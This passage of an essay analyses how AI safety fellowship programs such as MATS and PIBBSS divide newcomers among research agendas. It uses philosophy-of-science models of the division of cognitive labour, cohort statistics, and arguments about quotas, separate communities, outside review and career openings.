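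The priority rule may also do less to spread researchers across agendas in AI safety, because there is no agreed point at which alignment counts as solved. Instead of one prize for solving it, researchers get papers, grants and jobs along the way, and a crowded agenda can provide plenty of these. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions as well as individual incentives affect how scientists divide their work. Training programs are one such institution, and their choices matter more if incentives alone won't draw people to neglected agendas.

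### Followers and mavericks

Kitcher assumed that scientists know each method's chance of success, and defended this as an idealization of researchers' rough sense that a method is overcrowded. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) drops this assumption. Its simulated scientists explore a grid of 10,201 research approaches and can see only the squares near them. The height of each square represents the significance of what that approach would reveal, and the grid is mostly flat, with two hills.

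In the simulation, some scientists ignore what others have done. Followers prefer nearby approaches that someone has already tried, if those look better than their own. Mavericks prefer approaches that nobody has tried. Groups of ten mavericks found both hilltops in 99% of runs, compared with 12% for groups of 200 followers. A group of 400 mavericks had explored 90% of the significant squares after 200 rounds, while 400 followers had explored 17% after 1,000 rounds.

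Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought this was partly because mavericks opened paths that followers could use. But ten mavericks on their own explored 12% in the same number of rounds, so their own exploration could account for the whole increase. On its own, the simulation suggests that everyone should be a maverick. The case for a mixed community depends on the further assumption that mavericks cost more because they can't borrow other people's techniques and equipment.

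Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blamed that result on implausible modeling choices. Her alternative model did show a benefit from combining the two types, with one restriction. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions to errors and argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. The exact percentages are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many mavericks a real field needs.

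The simulation also assumes that everyone would judge the same results to be significant. Michelini and Osorio (2025) point out in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?* that models of science generally assume shared standards, although scientists often have different but legitimate ones. AI safety researchers do too. Some interpretability researchers would consider a complete explanation of a model more significant than a useful detector, while others would consider the detector more significant.

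Programs mostly train followers, since fellows begin with their mentor's methods and often the mentor's choice of problem. This need not be a failure, because a real newcomer can spend three months learning how to do research and then try something new, unlike simulated followers, who never change their strategy. It becomes a problem if almost no fellows go on to try something new.

### How long to keep an idea alive

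A field also has to decide when to stop exploring. Kevin Zollman's 2010 model suggests that researchers can agree too soon, even if each responds sensibly to the evidence. His example was research on stomach ulcers. *Communication and Diversity* (2014), a set of lecture slides on the model, recounts that a researcher named Palmer looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,000 patients in 1954 and found none. His method couldn't detect the kind that causes ulcers. Almost all researchers rejected the bacterial theory, and it took about thirty years to regain support. Two scientists later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

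In the model, each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods currently looks more likely to succeed, judging by their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees the same unlucky results, they may all abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more often right. Stubborn scientists could also keep a good method in use, but a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected might never agree. Zollman concluded that communities need transient diversity, in which people explore rival approaches long enough to find the best one and then converge on it.

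*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that the benefit of having fewer connections is fragile. Zollman had compared methods with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten scientists who each made 1,000 attempts per round, the benefit fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. In groups of 100, with Zollman's original success rates, fully connected scientists found the better method 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. Scientists arranged in a ring, each connected to two others, always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

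Rosenstock and colleagues still found transient diversity important in all the models they discussed. But they thought there were better ways to get it than restricting communication, such as having some people continue with an unpopular approach or requiring more evidence before anyone drops an approach. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) found that diversity helps only if the problems are difficult enough.

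AI safety is probably difficult in this sense, since researchers often can't tell for years which approach is working. That is a reason to keep a few people on agendas that look slightly worse, but not to keep fellows from different streams apart. One objection in the lecture slides is that Zollman's methods have fixed chances of success, while a real technique often improves as people learn to use it, then yields less once they have solved the easy problems. Early results are therefore weak grounds for dropping a new agenda or for giving an agenda a large share of people for the next decade.

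*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a group of scientists, some of whom can ask an AI tool for advice. Each research strategy is a series of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on others. Giving everyone the same advice helped only when the problem divided easily into separate parts and scientists relied on the tool moderately. Otherwise they converged too early and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations didn't reliably fix this, but fitting the advice to each scientist's situation helped in a much wider range of cases.

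The comparison between training programs and AI tools is only an analogy, but it adds to the older models, which mainly cover how many people choose each approach or whom they talk to. A shared syllabus could be harmless for separable skills, such as running experiments efficiently, but it would be riskier to give every fellow the same advice about which problem to choose, regardless of their strengths.

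### Agendas that fail together

Critics of concentration worry most about correlated mistakes, but having more agendas doesn't necessarily prevent them. Evaluations, control and interpretability use different methods, but much of the work on all three assumes that dangerous AI will resemble today's language models. If that assumption is wrong, all three could fail together. In the 60-person example, dividing people between two agendas with the same weakness would be worse for the field than putting everyone on the better one.

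A program that wants real variety should therefore ask what would have to be true for each agenda to work. Two interpretability projects that make different assumptions about how models represent concepts may be a better hedge than an interpretability project and an evaluation that both depend on models behaving normally during tests. A varied list of tracks can't show whether a program has this kind of variety.

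### When time is short

Many people in AI safety think advanced AI could arrive within a few years, which is probably the best argument for concentration. If halving the time has the same effect as halving the number of people, the best split in the 60-person example changes from 44 and 16 to 58 and 2, which is less than 0.1 points better than putting everyone on A. With so little time, researchers are still making the easy gains on the more promising agenda when advanced AI arrives.

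Kitcher also considered urgency in choosing between rival theories. Suppose exactly one of two theories is right, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If everyone works on the right one, the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the wrong one, it loses the same amount. If it divides its people, it may find out which theory is right and gain a smaller amount, u₂. Given enough people on each theory, the right one has a chance p of overcoming its problems. Dividing is better if:

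p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If one theory has a 60% chance of being right, the other has 40%, and p is 50%, dividing is better as long as u₂ is more than 40% of u₁. Urgency lowers u₂, because a late answer is less useful, but urgency doesn't help anyone tell which theory is right. If the two seem equally likely, that threshold is zero, and dividing is better however little time there is, provided a late answer would still have some value.

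Short timelines therefore justify concentration only when people also have good reason to prefer one agenda. They may still justify avoiding agendas that can't produce anything in time.

Very few people should be sure how much time is left, however, and a field can hedge across timelines as well as methods. It could put most newcomers on work that would help soon and keep a smaller group on slower agendas, large enough to make progress. If AI then took longer than expected, the field would have experienced people ready to train others in those agendas. If it had abandoned them, it would have to find new mentors, who would spend much of the extra time learning enough to teach.

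## What have programs done to widen their range, and has it worked?

In early 2024, MATS concluded that too much of its latest cohort had worked on interpretability. Rocket and colleagues announced that an advisory board would help choose mentors. They also announced plans for fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors, more research on evaluations, oversight and control, and at least two technical governance mentors by that summer.

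MATS did broadly what it had promised. MATS had at least four governance mentors in summer 2024. The advisory board started with the winter 2024-25 cohort, for which MATS says it deliberately reduced interpretability's share. The proportions of fellows changed as follows:

| Research area | Winter 2023-24 | Plan for summer 2024 | Winter 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 23% |
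| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Everything else | 21% | 21% | 23% |

The first cut to mechanistic interpretability's share of mentors was probably small. By one mentor's count, about 11 of the 39 mentors in summer 2024 worked on it, compared with about 8 of 23 the winter before. Most of the change came in the next cohort.

### Wider, or just different?

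The bottom row of the table hardly changes. Interpretability, oversight and control, and evaluations together had 79% of the fellows before the change, 79% in MATS's plan for the summer, and 77% by the next winter. MATS had mostly moved fellows out of one popular area and into two others.

The effective number of agendas at MATS rose from about 3.6 to 4.4. Evening out the three big areas as MATS did would by itself have raised the number to 4.2, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from rebalancing areas that were already large.

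That rebalancing helps if researchers never manage to make sense of a model's internals, because the field will have more people working on control. It doesn't protect against a mistake that all three areas share.

Governance was the clearest addition. Rocket and colleagues write that MATS had previously concentrated on technical research "to the exclusion of governance". In winter 2024-25 it had a small group of eight fellows under governance mentors, up from almost none.

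The advisory board's effect on range is harder to judge. All but one application had reviews from at least three advisors, and the median was four. MATS paid special attention to advisors who specialized in neglected areas. But only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations and two on cooperative AI, so one person's taste could have decided which agent foundations mentors got in. MATS also accepted one person after it had expected to settle the list, because they were very prominent in the field, and an exception like that can only help people who are already well known.

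For summer 2025, MATS added advisors from some of the less represented areas. They included Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize the theory conference ILIAD, and Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who had both mentored at MATS on cooperation between AI systems. I put more weight on this change than on the original board, because it gave mentors with unusual work more than one reader who understood it.

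### The seven tracks of autumn 2026

Two of the seven tracks in MATS's autumn 2026 cohort were new. One covers biosecurity, and the other covers founding and field-building. The cohort was MATS's first in autumn, part of a move to three cohorts a year.

MATS says it started the biosecurity track because existing defenses can't adapt as fast as AI systems are making dangerous biological work easier. Some of its streams would have been out of place in any earlier cohort. One studies how to stockpile protective equipment and build shelters against engineered pathogens, and another works on screening orders for synthetic DNA. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists a third, on mathematical modeling of which pandemic defenses give the best value for money. MATS welcomes epidemiologists, chemists and public-health specialists to the track, and tells applicants that their reasoning matters more than their credentials.

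However, it also seeks research with a realistic chance of changing outcomes within 6 to 12 months, so it widens the range of subjects but keeps the pressure for quick results. A new subject also doesn't guarantee new beliefs. For example, the stream on protective equipment is also open to research on how an AI system might use bioweapons to take over.

The founding track trains people to start and run organizations. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, the field has more promising ideas than managers to carry them out. Fellows spend 10 weeks building something under mentors who have done it before. A fellow working with Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact would spend the first week or two deciding what to build and the rest building it. Another mentor, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, has no personal interest in publishing papers. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with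 the interests of AI systems, wanted fellows to run events.

MATS also invited technical researchers with no machine-learning experience, along with policy professionals from fields such as nuclear policy and US-China relations. It said it was looking for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", and it repeated the invitation for the cohort starting in January 2027.

This invitation is in tension with how MATS scored empirical applicants for summer 2026, when it cut the research-skill score of anyone from a distant field by 40%. A physicist applying to an empirical stream under that rule would have been at a large disadvantage. The cut was part of the empirical formula, so the invitation may mean more in theory or biosecurity. Comparing how many people without machine-learning experience applied with how many received offers would show whether the invitation changed anything.

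The January 2027 cohort gives a rough idea of how varied the seven tracks are. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists these streams, some of them in more than one track:

| Track | Streams | Also under empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 37 | – |
| Policy and governance | 12 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 7 |
| Founding and field-building | 7 | 1 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 7 | 0 |
| Theory | 6 | 4 |
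| Systems security | 4 | 1 |

Excluding duplicates, 25 of the 62 streams (40%) fall outside the empirical track. In winter 2024-25, 12 of 38 mentors (32%) worked on governance or agency, the two areas least like today's empirical track. The categories don't match exactly, but the range seems to have grown.

It has grown unevenly, though. Most of the biosecurity streams are also empirical, so they apply machine-learning experiments to a new risk. Only two streams, those of the Alignment Research Center and Richard Ngo, are purely theoretical. Policy has become a substantial track in under three years, while theory is still about as small as agency was.

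Streams also vary in size. The Anthropic stream covers a group of mentors, so the share of fellows doing empirical research is probably higher than the share of streams that are empirical.

### Programs built around other disciplines

PIBBSS starts from people's disciplines instead of existing safety agendas. Its *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship describes the aim as bringing in ideas and people from fields that study intelligent behavior in natural systems. For example, an ecologist might know something about how large numbers of competing agents settle into a stable pattern that a machine-learning engineer would never have come across.

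PIBBSS's first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors for 12 weeks, and cohorts are still about that size. At the time, PIBBSS argued that interdisciplinary work was likely to be neglected because the disciplines are so far apart. But it was skeptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and wanted a specific reason to expect each combination to help. It counts more than 73 alumni who later worked in universities, government or AI safety labs, or took up independent research. That seems good for a program this small, although "independent research" can describe anything from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs.

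A program can bring in new disciplines and still contribute to a familiar research agenda. In early 2026, PIBBSS's parent organization, now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), offered a mathematics postdoc. As PrincInt describes it, the postdoc would study the mathematical foundations of interpretability, using tools such as renormalization, a method physicists use to relate a system's behavior at different scales. If research were counted by topic, this work would fall under interpretability, along with sparse autoencoders. Yet its assumptions and methods are quite different, and it could succeed where sparse autoencoders failed. PIBBSS may therefore add more variety than its list of topics suggests.

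A cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town has also built on PIBBSS's format, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The foundation provided money and research oversight, and the University of Cape Town was a partner. PIBBSS then chose the same city for its own first winter cohort, from November 2026 to February 2027. These programs give people who can't easily move to Berkeley or London a way into the field, and some of them may bring different views of which risks matter.

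Other programs serve people whom MATS mostly doesn't. AI Safety Camp runs unpaid part-time projects, some of which involve no research. Dovetail, a small group led by Alex Altair, has run a fellowship in agent foundations. In 2024, Akash wanted MATS to move toward ERA's heavier emphasis on governance. Kidd treated the two programs as complementary, replying that if ERA disappeared, MATS would do its best to support many of ERA's governance mentors.

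ERA still trains technical researchers, and their projects would fit easily into MATS. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes one who was testing for misbehavior with supervisors from the UK AI Security Institute, had previously worked on AI control with Redwood Research, and was about to join MIRI. Both the institute and Redwood also provide mentors for MATS, and a separate program with supervisors from the same organizations adds places without adding much range.

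Something similar happened in biosecurity. Pivotal, which runs fellowships in London, held its first biodefense fellowship from August to October 2026. It funded nine weeks of research and didn't require biology experience. MATS's biosecurity track opened on September 28. Both programs had mentors from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Biosecurity was probably neglected enough to justify two new programs. But if every program tries to fill the same gap in the same year, they may all recruit from one small group of mentors and leave other gaps open.

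### A pipeline built for researchers

Chris Clay's complaint is about jobs more than agendas. After a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, Clay spent six months applying to further programs without success, then about 30 hours studying how people enter the field. Clay counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships but knew of only three for people who didn't want to be researchers, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet 25 leaders in effective altruism had said in a survey that the skills they most wanted were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement.

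Clay thinks this does harm in several ways. Someone in the top 6% of researchers may miss out on a fellowship that takes the top 5%, even though they might have been in the top 1% at government work. People who see only research fellowships conclude that research is the only way into the field. Employers also come to treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, even for management jobs, so the people who run organizations and talk to politicians are former researchers using their second-best skill.

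If Clay is right, adding research agendas won't fix the problem, because a program could cover twenty agendas and still select one type of person. The problem would also affect worldviews, since former researchers with the same training would make the decisions about strategy as well as do the research.

Clay's essay imagined an employer choosing between a MATS alumnus who became a research manager and a business-school graduate who had managed people at a technology company. In a good reply, a commenter with a lot of hiring experience said they would pick the alumnus, because technical people can learn to manage people adequately but managers can't learn enough of the technical side to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and said that the non-technical people they had taught mathematics at an effective altruism organization all dropped out.

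This reply is convincing for managers of technical teams, but much less so for someone who organizes events, runs an office or explains AI risk on television. Another commenter suggested a fellowship in operations, but saw that it might be difficult because a beginner's weak research project usually wastes only a mentor's time, whereas bad accounting or a mishandled visa can seriously hurt a small organization.

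MATS's founding track partly addresses Clay's point, since it accepts operators and managers without a research background. But some of its mentors still set high requirements. Halcyon, an investor that mentors in the track, wanted at least five years of relevant experience for its generalist projects.

### Choosing between the remedies

Reserving places for neglected agendas is the quickest way to change a cohort. MATS doesn't use fixed quotas, but it does something similar by choosing some mentors rated between 5 and 7 out of 10 because they add variety. A better-rated mentor may lose a place as a result, but this can still be worthwhile if that mentor's area is already crowded.

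However, a quota's effect depends on how streams are labeled. If MATS had reserved a fifth of its streams for "biosecurity or theory", the January 2027 list would easily meet the target, but most of the streams that counted would also be empirical. Quotas also can't create good mentors. When MATS looked for governance mentors in 2023, hardly anyone was interested, and a strict quota would have led to either empty places or poor supervision.

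Separate programs avoid some of this because they can recruit in their own way. A biologist who would never apply to an alignment program might apply to PIBBSS. In 2024, Kidd was considering alternative programs for governance researchers who didn't want to associate with the alignment community. But each program needs its own staff and selection process, and small ones can be expensive per participant. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists $1,686,290 in grants from Open Philanthropy for a PIBBSS summer fellowship. If that paid for a single cohort of 20, it came to about $84,000 per participant.

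PIBBSS is independent of MATS's mentors and methods, but the two programs share a major funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). If it lost interest in unusual research, that would affect both programs.

Wentworth goes further in *The Field of AI Alignment*, proposing that newly recruited physicists form a community mostly separate from the existing field, which he thinks rewards progress on easy problems. His model is ILIAD, where people working on what he considers the core problems had already begun to seek each other out.

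A separate community might widen the field's range in a way a quota can't, because it changes whose approval people want. Alice, the newcomer in Wentworth's story who gave up after a few months, might have continued among colleagues who could recognize partial progress. A separate community could also keep people from abandoning an unfashionable idea after a run of bad early results, as happens in Zollman's model when scientists share less information.

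But a separate community can also develop a narrow worldview. It would lose contact with the experiments that show when a theorist's assumption is wrong, and with employers who might hire its members. Even people close to ILIAD disagreed about Wentworth's essay. A later reviewer noted that Gietelink Oldenziel had criticized it, while another theorist liked it. A more favorable reviewer found the essay insightful but disliked the idea of organizing a field around one big problem, and thought people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity. A community that admitted only people working on Wentworth's list of core problems would exclude them. In practice, ILIAD's organizers have stayed connected to the mainstream. Gietelink Oldenziel advised MATS on mentors less than a year after the essay appeared.

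Outside review tries to catch researchers' mistakes without changing where they work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of eight principles for anyone who makes a safety claim. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish failures, keep a list of what they don't know, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major claim, in which an independent team tries to disprove the result. Reviewers would score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle.

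A pilot study for the proposal checked ten alignment papers for simple signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. This suggests that fewer than about 28% of alignment papers cite any of these checks, though the sample was small and only one person coded it. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way.

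Replication attempts by skeptics might have exposed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders sooner. Training programs are well placed to organize such attempts, because repeating someone else's result is good practice for a beginner and MATS has dozens of streams that could test each other's claims.

The main drawback is the time the code takes. A fellow with 12 weeks can't easily register a plan, finish the research and wait for another team to attack it. The proposal also acknowledges that anyone who adopts the code alone would be at a disadvantage, because competitors could publish sooner with less evidence. The code covers only research that people do, so it could show that a popular method doesn't work but not that nobody is studying slow loss of human influence. Applied strictly, it could even narrow the field, because strategy and conceptual research rarely produce the data and software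 needed to meet several of the principles.

### When there is nowhere to go next

All of these remedies except outside review can fail after the program ends. Suppose a program gives 20 of its 100 places to a neglected agenda, but employers and funders then have 60 openings for people on popular agendas and only five for people on the neglected one. If everyone competes for these openings, the neglected agenda ends up with five of the 65 posts, or 8%, and the other 15 people trained in it learn another agenda or leave. The neglected agenda would have ended up with the same five posts if the program had trained ten people in it instead of 20.

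Something similar happened to agent foundations. MIRI, which had been one of the few places doing this research, turned toward technical governance. Kidd wrote in 2024 that he would have been excited to see five researchers continue their work on empirical agent foundations there. One of them, the MATS alumnus Peter Barnett, was by then exploring technical governance with MIRI instead. A survey of alumni careers would count him as a success because he still had a job in AI safety, even though agent foundations had lost a researcher.

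Someone whose research agenda no employer is hiring for has an obvious alternative, which is to start an organization. In the same comments, Kidd said he knew many alumni who had founded projects or were trying to, and that they had substantial difficulty raising enough money. One reader thought $300,000 would pay three people for about nine months and should be fairly easy to raise. Kidd thought the amount was reasonable, if a little low, but asked why the reader expected raising it to be easy. Another commenter said funders had come to favor the kinds of research that AI companies can do.

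MATS now reports the opposite problem, writing in its 2026 description of the founding track that available money is growing faster than organizations' ability to use it. Both statements could be true, because a surplus of money for fast-growing organizations doesn't help a theorist who needs two uninterrupted years for research. Halcyon, for example, wanted fellows who would build products or organizations. Grants such as those from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project may better suit researchers who already have a university post, since they can work on alignment without leaving their department.

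Kidd asked whether there were enough junior policy jobs to justify steering people who were already good at machine learning into governance, and whether experienced policy researchers would get those jobs anyway. He also thought policy jobs often paid worse than equally useful jobs at AI companies. A program that opens a governance track without checking the availability and pay of policy jobs may train people who then go to work at AI companies instead.

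MATS's published career figures don't show how common these problems are. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but that figure combines all tracks. Separate figures for theory, governance and interpretability, along with the number of alumni still working on their original agenda, would show which fields have too few openings.

A program could also create some openings itself. MATS's extension already pays fellows $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Theorists need little computing, so keeping five of them for a year after the main program would cost about $460,000 in stipends.
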